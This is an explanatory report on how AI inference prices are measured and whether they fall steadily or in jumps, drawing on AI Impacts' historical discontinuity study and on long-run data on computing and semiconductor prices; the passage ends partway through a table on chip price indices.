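# Cost Trends of AI Inference and Whether They Show Discontinuities

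## Prices, costs and two kinds of break

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants, produce mostly text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell this output by volume to firms and software developers. Developers pay the large cost of training a model once, but inference costs money each time anyone uses the model, so its price largely determines which uses are worth paying for.

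The price of having a language model do a given piece of work has fallen many-fold since 2021. It is hard to tell whether it fell steadily or in sudden breaks, partly because "the price" can mean several different things, and a break in one may not appear in the others.

### Tokens and the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. Providers post one price per million tokens of input (the user's question and any documents sent with it) and a higher price per million tokens of output (the text the model generates). In November 2026, OpenAI listed its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 for input and $40 for output.

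Suppose a law firm sends this model 300,000 tokens of contracts and gets back 100,000 tokens of summaries. The input costs 0.3 × $8 = $2.40 and the output costs 0.1 × $40 = $4.00, for a total of $6.40. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens for "cached" input, meaning text it has stored after processing it in a recent request. If 200,000 of the input tokens were cached, the total would drop to $4.88.

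Analysts who want a single number per model use a blended price, a weighted average of the posted input and output prices. They usually weight input to output three to one, which for GPT-6.2 Astra gives (3 × $8 + $40) / 4 = $16 per million tokens. At that price, the law firm's 400,000 tokens again come to $6.40, because the firm also uses three input tokens for every output token.

A blended price depends on the weights used. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose three-to-one blend other researchers adopted, now assumes seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. On those weights GPT-6.2 Astra costs $5.88. An analyst who joined the old series to the new one without noticing the change would record a 63 per cent fall, even though the model's price had stayed the same. Breaks of this kind come from how the series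 was built, and they are easy to mistake for real price changes.

The amount of text in a token can vary slightly between models because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Posted prices generally refer to the model's own tokens, so the price of a million tokens may cover more text with one model than with another.

### List price, effective price and cost of supply

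The list price is the price per million tokens that a provider publishes. One model can have several list prices. OpenAI takes 30 per cent off GPT-6.2 Astra's standard rates for eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40 per cent off for those that can wait eight. Its "Ultrafast" service costs three times the standard rate.

The effective price is what buyers pay per token, after discounts, for the models they choose. It can differ greatly from the list price. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a list price of $10 per million input tokens. Anthropic charges 2.5 per cent of that for cached input and halves its prices for batch jobs. Customers can combine the two discounts, so a cached token in a batch job costs one eightieth of the list price. Temporary offers widen the gap further because they leave the list price unchanged. Under Anthropic's rate card, promotional pricing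 "is not a list price".

Buyers can also lower their effective price by switching to cheaper models. Ramp, a spending-management company, therefore tracks what firms actually pay per token. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) discusses this series as evidence on the strength of AI demand. Several such indices now exist, and in *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) cautions that none captures all activity.

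The cost of supply is what the provider spends on chips, electricity, buildings and staff to produce the tokens. Engineering lowers this cost. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes software changes that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 per cent, and a custom chip that produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak as the commercial systems in the same tests. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small one is cheaper to run.

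Prices can rise or fall without a matching change in the cost of supply. Google set the list price of its Gemini 4 Carbon model to double on 1 December 2026, from $2 to $4 for input and from $10 to $20 for output, a schedule that Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found "really confusing". A price that doubles on a pre-announced date reflects a commercial decision, but it would still appear as a sharp break in a chart of list prices. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and the rents for GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing) moved in opposite directions over 2026 as a whole. So a sudden drop in price may mean that tokens became cheaper to make, or only that sellers accepted a thinner margin. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, considered whether thinner margins explained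 earlier price drops and found no clear evidence that they did, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because outsiders see little of what providers spend per token.

### Paying for tokens or for finished work

Customers buy tokens to get tasks done. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued at the model's launch that token pricing "doesn't make any sense" any more and that customers want a price per task. Brockman was selling an expensive model, but his point holds regardless, because models differ in how many tokens they use on the same problem. "Reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, use a great many.

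*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) expresses this idea as a formula. Let C be the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and R the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a buyer needs 1/R of them on average to get one correct answer, so the expected cost of a correct answer is C/R. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in ten costs 20 cents per correct answer. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds eight times in ten costs 12.5 cents per correct answer, so it is the better buy even though each attempt costs five times as much. The formula leaves out the labour of checking which attempt succeeded. Counting it would favour the second model further.

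Price per token and price per task can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To answer about 27 per cent of the problems correctly, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but its total cost was roughly a third of o4-mini's.

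### Holding quality constant

In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 10 cents for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. A customer who switched from Astra to Luna paid a hundredth as much per token, but for a different product. It is just as common to overlook an improvement in the product when the price falls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's price as $8 for input and $40 for output, 20 per cent less than the $10 and $50 charged for Fable 5.1. The score on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, also rose from 32.4 to 49.1 per cent between the two versions, so the price cut alone leaves out most of what changed for the buyer.

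Answering this question requires a quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a fixed level of capability, whichever model delivers it. Researchers estimate this price in three main ways.

A matched-model index follows the same products from month to month and averages their price changes. Statistical agencies like the method because it compares each product only with itself. But a new model enters the comparison only in its second month on sale, so the index misses any gain the model brought at launch.

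A fixed-score series records, at each date, the lowest price of any model that reaches a chosen score on a benchmark (a standard test). Epoch AI builds its series this way and fits a trend line through the record lows. It leaves reasoning models out of its per-token comparisons because they produce long outputs, which makes them more expensive to use than their per-token prices suggest.

A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how prices change when quality is held constant. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates each model's capability θ from many benchmark scores, then fits log(price) = α + βθ + δ + error, where β measures how much price rises with capability and δ takes a separate value for each month. The index is the month-to-month change in δ.

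The choice among the three matters a lot in this market. In an invented example from Zhu, three models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 4 enter in turn, each at a slightly lower price than the last, and each model's price then falls slowly. A matched-model index shows only the slow decline, while the price per unit of capability roughly halves each time a model enters. The example also shows why quality-adjusted prices fall in steps. New models arrive on particular days and prices change little in between, so a visible step is normal even when the long-run trend is steady.

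### Logarithmic scales and rates of fall

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) records input prices from one cent to $150 per million tokens, and a drop from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. On a linear chart 15 centimetres high with $150 at the top, the GPT-3 price would be 6 centimetres above the axis and the Gemini price a tenth of a millimetre. All prices below a dollar would be within a millimetre of the axis and hard to tell apart.

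A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal distances to equal ratios. The drop from $100 to $10 takes up as much height as the drop from $1 to 10 cents. A price that falls by the same percentage every year traces a straight line, and a steeper line means a faster fall. Breaks are easier to find on this scale because people can spot a gap or a kink in a straight line more easily than they can judge whether a curve bends as it should.

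The steepness of that line is the log rate, the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the price. If a price falls from $10 to $6 in a year, the log rate is ln 10 − ln 6 = 2.30 − 1.79 = 0.51. After t years, a price falling at log rate r is e^(−rt) times its starting value. The percentage fall in a year is therefore 1 − e^(−r). The annual factor, how many times cheaper the product becomes in a year, is e^r. The halving time is 0.693/r years, where 0.693 is ln 2.

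| Log rate per year | Fall in one year | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 1.11 | 6.9 years |
| 0.51 | 40% | 1.67 | 16 months |
| 0.69 | 50% | 2 | 12 months |
| 2.30 | 90% | 10 | 3.6 months |
| 4.61 | 99% | 100 | 1.8 months |

Percentages make the fastest price falls in this table look more alike than they are. A fall of 99 per cent leaves a price ten times lower than a fall of 90 per cent does. Percentage falls also cannot be added over time, whereas log changes can. Two successive falls of 40 per cent make a fall of 64 per cent, but the equivalent log changes of 0.51 add up to 1.02.

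Annual factors have the opposite problem, since they compound faster than people expect. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47 per cent a quarter, which leaves 0.53 of the original cost after three months and about a thirteenth (0.53⁴) after a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that, at that pace, a $50,000 car would sell for $296 two years later.

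### Jumps, trend breaks and noise

A jump is a sudden, one-off change in level that is larger than expected from the past trend and its usual noise. A trend break is a lasting change in how fast the series falls. "Discontinuity" covers both. The invented prices below, for one fixed task, show the difference. In the first column, the price halves every year, with no jump or trend break.

| Year | Steady trend | Jump in year 3 | Trend break after year 2 | Noise only |
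|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $64 | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| 1 | $32 | $32 | $32 | $36 |
| 2 | $16 | $16 | $16 | $14 |
| 3 | $8 | $2 | $4 | $9 |
| 4 | $4 | $1 | $1 | $3.50 |
| 5 | $2 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $2.20 |
| 6 | $1 | $0.25 | $0.06 | $0.95 |

With the jump, the price in year 3 falls to an eighth of the previous year's price instead of half, and then goes back to halving each year. A logarithmic chart shows this as two parallel lines with a drop between them. With the trend break, the price starts to fall fourfold a year instead of twofold, so the line becomes steeper without a sudden drop.

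The last column has neither kind of break. Every price lies within 13 per cent of the steady trend, and each fast year is followed by a slow one. But the yearly falls range from 36 to 61 per cent, so year 2 or year 4 might look like an acceleration if viewed alone. Deciding whether a real series contains a break depends largely on knowing how much scatter of this kind to expect, which is a lot for a product whose price moves in steps.

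The size of a jump also means little without comparison to the earlier trend. The jump in the table made the task four times cheaper than the trend would have. Since the trend halved the cost every year, the jump put the series two years ahead. The same fourfold drop represents less time when the trend is faster. It would equal about 14 years of progress for a technology that gets cheaper at a log rate of 0.10, and about seven months for one that gets cheaper tenfold a year.

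The two kinds of break cause different forecasting errors. Suppose a forecaster extends the steady trend from year 2. After the jump, the forecast is four times the actual price from year 3 on, because every price level arrives two years early, and lowering the line once corrects it permanently. After the trend break, the forecast is twice the actual price in year 3, 16 times in year 6 and 256 times in year 10. Trend breaks do occur in AI data. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a forecast that uses the older slope falls another 8 points behind each year. Correcting the forecast requires a new estimate of the slope from data after the break, and at first there is hardly any. In year 4 of the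 table, both broken series stand at $1 with only two observations each since the break, and ordinary noise could easily hide which is which. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) has this problem with a suspected break in how many tokens companies use. It has only weeks of data from after the break, so it treats its own earlier growth projections as upper bounds until two quarters of new figures have come in.

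## Sudden jumps in thirty-seven historical technology trends

A forecaster with only two or three observations since a suspected break can at least check how often other technologies have jumped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tried to find this out in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which grew until 2020. The group wanted a historical baseline for the chance that AI would jump ahead of its past trend.

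### From ninety suggestions to a set of trends

The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. Many were responses to questions on Facebook and Quora or to a bounty on the group's website, and the researchers found others by searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they never started or never finished work on around fifty of the suggestions.

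To turn a suggestion such as "Eli Whitney's cotton gin" into a measurable trend, the researchers had to choose a metric, for example the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, and find historical figures for it. They often chose the metric based on which figures were available. They avoided metrics likely to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street.

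The group covered about 21 subjects, and one subject could yield several trends. The height of structures yielded four, including the tallest structure ever built and the tallest one still standing. The group reported 37 trends when it announced its findings and 38 in the full results, and its percentages use 38.

### Measuring a jump in years

For each new point in a series, the researchers calculated the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the earlier trend. They treated that trend as either linear (growing by the same amount each year) or exponential (growing by the same percentage each year). They started a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row.

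They then extended the old trend and measured the surprise in years:

years ahead of trend = (progress since the last point ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last point

In a hypothetical example from AI Impacts, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the new point is 95 years ahead of trend. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. If the natural log of a price had been falling by r a year, and the price then falls by a factor of F over t years, the new price is (ln F)/r − t years ahead of trend.

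The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so progress that only returns a technology to its old trend does not count as a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the jump is zero.

The group called a jump moderate if it was worth at least ten years of progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. It did not classify points with fewer than two earlier observations unless it had other evidence about the trend. Finally, a researcher judged by eye, rather than with a statistical test, whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the new point to stand out from it, and if so called the jump "robust".

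### A worked case: superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when cold enough. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* tracks the highest temperature at which any known material did this. The record rose from 4.15 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, an average of about 0.41 K a year.

In 1987 a ceramic made with yttrium, barium and copper raised the record to 93 K. The gain of 58 K equals about 141 years of progress at 0.41 K a year. One year had passed, so the material was 140 years ahead of trend. The researchers judged this a clear departure from the trend, so it counted as both large and robust.

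The 1986 record, set by a related ceramic, was 26 years ahead of the earlier trend, but the researchers did not count the jump as robust because that trend had been uneven. The record mostly surprised theorists, who had thought superconductivity impossible above about 30 K.

After 1987 the record rose by 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times the old rate, so the jump came with a trend break. The size of the jump depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. If it was exponential, the natural logarithm of the record rose by 0.0284 a year. The step from 35 K to 93 K raised the logarithm by 0.977, which is about 34 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves 33 years, which is only a moderate jump.

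### Ten large jumps

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
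| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
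| 1987 | Yttrium ceramic | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too unclear for the researchers to call these jumps robust.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of some kind and 12 (32 per cent) contained a large, robust one. On average, large, robust jumps made up only 1.4 per cent of a trend's new data points but accounted for 14 per cent of its total progress.

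AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* looks for circumstances that the jumps had in common. Four of the ten events involved speed across the Atlantic, and two of those, the flight and the missile, suggest a mechanism. Early aeroplanes were already about as fast as ocean liners, but they could not fly the 1,600 miles needed, so they got faster for years without changing the Atlantic record. When they gained enough range in 1919, the first crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's. Steady progress can therefore produce a jump in any series that has an entry requirement. A fixed-score price series has one, since a cheap model counts only if it reaches the score.

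The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should lower the cost forecast and also raise the odds of faster progress afterwards.

The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Builders can often push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years because its owners could never fill it. A measure of overall performance or value would have reflected that failure.

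Two of the trends came from AI: the ratings of the best chess programs, and error rates in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years or more.

### The few trends about cost

Few of the trends directly concern prices. AI Impacts classed only three as rough measures of overall value, which reflect both cost and performance. It found no jumps in these three, but noted that they were unusually hard to measure, so it could easily have missed one.

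The real price of books in England is one of these trends. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses an index by the economic historian Gregory Clark, in which the price drops sharply after the printing press arrived in the fifteenth century. The price had also dropped sharply around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment. If the trend starts after that first drop, the press produced a jump on almost any plausible estimate of the earlier rate, but if the first drop is included, printed books may have continued a long decline. Clark found only 32 price quotes from before 1450, too few to show which interpretation is right.

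Printing also suggests that a sudden drop in production cost can reach buyers as a smaller drop in price. By one estimate, the labour cost of producing a book fell by a factor of 341. By another, the real price of books in the Netherlands fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, or less than 2 per cent a year. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but a book's price also had to cover paper and other costs that the press did not cut.

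Nuclear weapons show the sharpest contrast between a technical measure and a cost measure. They were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, questioned the use of that measure, since energy per dollar may be more relevant if the goal is to cause explosions cheaply.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the cost of explosive energy in 2014 dollars. An early nuclear bomb cost about $335 million to make and released the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 per ton. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate, another explosive, cost about $5,600. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The conventional figures cover only the explosive material, so they understate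 the cost of a finished bomb. Even so, there is no sign of a sudden gain in energy per dollar.

The gain in cost-effectiveness seems to have come in the years after the war. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that nuclear bombs cost about as much as conventional explosives during the war and were ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred. AI Impacts estimates a cost of very roughly $400 per ton of TNT for a set of weapons that the United States planned in 2013.

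The evidence on other costs is even more limited. The group tentatively doubted that Whitney's cotton gin caused a large jump in the cost of cleaning cotton, though it may have caused a moderate one. Three poorly measured trends cannot show that costs never jump. But there is reason to expect costs to change more smoothly than technical features do, because a new technology can begin to displace an old one as soon as it is slightly cheaper.

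### Objections to the results

The researchers looked for technologies whose progress seemed abrupt, so the 32 per cent figure cannot be the rate for technology in general. AI Impacts acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid selecting for jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about them. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps were "big". Sempere guessed that a third of these would prove large and robust under thorough investigation, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

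The result depends heavily on that guess. A member of AI Impacts replied in the comments that the group had already investigated eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. This suggests that more than a third would survive investigation. But the commenter also pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, are fields containing many technologies, so the rate for any single technology should be lower. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24 per cent of the broad entries and 24 per cent of the narrow ones. With so few cases, any rate from a few per cent to a third remains plausible.

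Another weakness is that the result can depend on where the trend begins. The Eiffel Tower, at 300 metres, beat the previous record by 131 metres. For the tallest structures ever built, the researchers started the trend in prehistory. The record had since risen by an average of little more than a centimetre a year, so the tower came out more than 9,000 years ahead of the trend. For the tallest structures still standing, they started the trend in 1874, after which the record had risen by 2.2 metres a year, so the tower was only 54 years ahead.

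The assumed shape of the curve can matter as much. The size of British warships grew faster than exponentially for two centuries, and extending that curve puts the *Great Eastern* 11 to 13 years ahead of trend instead of about 400. Land speed records show no ten-year jumps against a single straight line, but four if the researcher splits the history into several lines. The records clearly had a trend break around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, when the yearly gain went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour.

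A commenter on Sempere's post argued that anyone who searches through enough archives and variables can make any development look continuous, so it is more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. Sempere replied that a series of small steps can still count as a jump if they come fast enough, as successive versions of radar did in the Second World War.

Sparse data can also create jumps. If records are missing, the last known point is too low and the earlier rate of progress may be too slow, and both errors make the next point look more surprising. Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in cotton cleaned per worker. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead, probably because nobody knows what other machines existed then. The data on book production has only one figure per century before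 1500, so a hundred-year jump in it is not very surprising.

The group guarded against this by labelling only some jumps "robust", which excluded 68 of the 88 jumps in the data. Sempere thought this excluded too many, including real jumps with poor records, such as the one in book prices after the printing press. The count of ten may therefore be too low as well as too high. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, expected many small errors in the details but would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

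### Ten years on a fast trend

Because the measure divides by the earlier rate, a small step can count as a large jump on a slow trend. When Rouen Cathedral became the tallest standing structure in 1876, it beat the previous record by less than 4 metres, or about 3 per cent. The record had barely risen since antiquity, so those few metres equalled 307 years of progress at the earlier rate.

When prices are already falling fast, even a very large sudden drop may not count as a discontinuity. The table shows how far below the trend a price would have to fall to be ten years ahead of it. The last column shows how many years ahead a sudden extra tenfold fall would put the price.

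| Earlier trend: times cheaper each year | Extra fall needed for a ten-year jump | Years ahead after an extra tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 2.8-fold | 22 |
| 1.67 | about 169-fold | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1,024-fold | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10-billion-fold | 1 |

The last row follows from raising ten to the tenth power. If a price already falls tenfold a year, a ten-year jump would cut a price of $10 per million tokens to a billionth of a dollar overnight. A large jump, worth a hundred years, would require the price to fall by a factor of 10^100. An overnight price cut of 90 per cent would be only one year ahead of trend, far short of the ten-year threshold.

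A commenter on Sempere's post ran into the same difficulty with spending on AI. If a government had secretly spent $1 trillion on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, spending would have jumped ten-thousandfold. But given how fast computing for AI was then growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, so it would not have counted as a discontinuity under the group's rules.

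A finding of "no ten-year jump" would therefore be almost uninformative for language model prices. An analyst can still use the measure with thresholds of months instead of decades, if they also report the size of the drop as a factor. Buyers can see from the factor how much cheaper the product became, and forecasters can see from the years how early that happened.

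## The cost of computing since the nineteenth century

AI Impacts found few long records of cost. Computing has one of the longest, because people paid for arithmetic well before electronic machines could do it. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gathers prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the desktop computers of 2006. Other economists have extended this record using the prices of computer chips.

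The cost curve has four apparent breaks. The cost of computing began to fall quickly in the 1940s, chip prices began to fall faster around 1994 and more slowly around 2001, and the official index of chip prices almost stopped falling after 2009. New technology caused the first break but explains only part of the faster decline between 1994 and 2001. Economists still disagree about the near halt after 2009.

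### One scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus defined one standard computation per second as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

No single test covers the whole period, because the tasks changed as the machines improved. Nordhaus measured early machines mainly by how long they took to add. The adding-machine maker Burroughs reported in 1909 that a clerk with one of its machines could add a column of figures six times as fast as by hand. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that also accounts for memory and the time spent on input and output. Later machines have scores on benchmark suites, which measure how fast they run whole programs such as chess or image recognition.

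Reference machines link one measure to the next. One of them, the VAX 11-780 of the 1970s, was about 150 million times as powerful as a person with a pencil. Errors can build up along the chain, so Nordhaus had a colleague time an ordinary Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation in the direct test and 410 billion times as fast according to the chained index. This 15 per cent gap hardly matters in a series that changes by a factor of trillions.

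To convert speed into cost, Nordhaus assumed a real interest rate of 10 per cent, depreciation of 10 per cent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. A machine that cost $1,000 therefore had a capital cost of about $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour. Nordhaus added operating costs and divided the total by the machine's computing power.

A million standard computations took a person 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 dollars. On the typical machine of 2000 to 2006, they cost about one seven-billionth of a dollar. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion after inflation and by a factor of 73 trillion relative to wages. Nordhaus thought these figures probably understated the decline, because modern computers also do things that no number of clerks could have done.

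### The break of the 1940s

The cost fell by an average of about 17 per cent a year over the 156 years, but that average combines two very different eras. The table gives Nordhaus's estimates for each period, with the log rates converted into yearly falls.

| Period | Log rate per year | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 0.451 | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | 35% |
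| 1965–75 | 0.363 | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 0.216 | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 46% |

The rate of change in the cost of computing before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. A forecaster who extended that trend from 1945 would have overestimated the cost in 1955 by a factor of about 86.

Nordhaus dated the break with a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given year fit the data better than a single trend. The best-fitting year was 1944, but the years around it fit almost as well. The date makes sense because engineers were then replacing mechanical calculators with relays and vacuum tubes, and the idea of a stored program dates from the same decade.

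Poor early data cannot explain a change this large. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over the 95 years from 1850 to 1945, would change the log rate by only about 0.01 a year, while the rate rose by 0.445.

The table cannot show whether the cost also jumped, because Nordhaus fitted a spline. His spline is a line made of straight segments that must meet at 1945 and every tenth year after it, so it can show a trend break but not a jump.

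In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900 to 1939, but the median cost of a million computations fell only from $92 to $26. By the 1960s it was 3 cents, so most of the fall in cost came after the large increase in speed in the 1940s. Medians for whole decades are too coarse to rule out a smaller sudden drop in cost within the 1940s.

The rate was not steady after 1945 either. It slowed in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and more than tripled after 1985. The fast decline also began two decades before Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, made the prediction now called Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. (A transistor is the tiny switch from which engineers build chips.)

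### Faster in 1994, slower in 2001

A second speed-up came in the 1990s, when the prices of microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, began to fall faster. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 30 per cent a year from 1988 to 1994, 63 per cent a year from 1994 to 2001, and about 40 per cent a year from 2001 to 2004. Statistical tests that did not assume when the trend changed found breaks in the second quarter of 1994 and the fourth quarter of 2001.

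Economists had often read such changes as changes in the pace of technology. Aizcorbe and colleagues checked this by splitting the price into parts:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

They calculated the markup, the ratio of price to cost, from the accounts of Intel, the dominant maker of microprocessors. If profit is a share B of sales, the markup is 1/(1 − B). A company whose profits are 30 per cent of sales charges 1.43 times its costs. If the profit share rises to 40 per cent, the markup rises to 1.67, and prices go up by 17 per cent with no change in production costs.

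The last item, the residual, covers everything a transistor count misses, including better chip design and data errors. The next table shows how much each part contributed to the two changes in the yearly rate. A minus sign means the part made prices fall faster.

| Contribution, in percentage points a year | Change after 1994 | Change after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's markup | −8.1 | +16.5 |
| Cost per transistor | −2.6 | +9.2 |
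| Interaction of the two | +2.7 | −4.7 |
| Residual: other quality gains and errors | −25.2 | +1.6 |
| Total change in the rate | −33.1 | +22.6 |

Margins account for about a quarter of the speed-up after 1994, and nearly all the rest is in the residual. Aizcorbe and colleagues thought the residual mostly reflected real improvements, such as fast memory built into the chip, and buyers who had become more willing to pay for speed as the internet spread. Their explanation is plausible, but a residual is weak evidence for any particular cause.

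After 2001 the markup accounts for 16.5 of the 22.6 points, or almost three quarters of the slowdown. This result depends heavily on the choice of 2001, though. If the period of fast decline ends in 2000 instead, the markup contributes only 5 points and cost per transistor becomes the main factor. Intel's margin was unusually low in 2001, after the technology boom collapsed, so a comparison that starts there exaggerates the later recovery.

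The cost figures also change when Intel sells a different mix of chips or spreads its fixed costs over more of them, so Aizcorbe and colleagues looked for evidence of technical progress that did not depend on prices. The industry measures progress by the time manufacturers need to make the smallest feature on a chip 30 per cent narrower. Intel took an average of 2.9 years until 1994 and 1.8 years from then until 2005, and it did not return to the slower pace after 2001.

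In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) calculates how such a change affects prices. Shrinking a feature by 30 per cent in both directions roughly halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If a given area of silicon costs the same to process, the cost of a transistor halves with each cycle, which is a fall of 21 per cent a year on a three-year cycle and almost 30 per cent on a two-year cycle. Technology did speed up in the 1990s, but cheaper transistors alone would have made prices fall only 8 or 9 percentage points a year faster, whereas prices fell 33 points faster.

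The best evidence on the slowdown comes from Intel's figures for the cost of producing its most advanced chips, which exclude research spending and most of the effect of changes in product mix. Cost per transistor fell by about 35 per cent a year from 1995 to 2005, with no visible change in 2001. Aizcorbe and colleagues concluded that the price trend broke in 2001 but the pace of technological progress did not change.

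### A halt in the official index

The decline in prices then slowed much more sharply in the official figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index showed microprocessor prices falling by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 6 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013. In log terms, the annual rate of decline fell by about nine tenths, from 0.65 to 0.06.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found this hard to believe, since the chips were still getting much better. They traced the problem to Intel's list prices, which had become less likely to fall as better chips arrived. Intel had cut the list price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did so for only about 60 per cent of the chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 per cent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

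The official index was a matched-model index, so it measured price changes only on chips already on sale. An invented example shows why sticky prices mattered so much. Chip A scores 100 on performance and costs $300. A year later, the maker launches chip B, which scores 150 and also costs $300.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, price of A cut | Year 2, price of A sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, score 100 | $300 | $200 | $300 |
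| Chip B, score 150 | not on sale | $300 | $300 |
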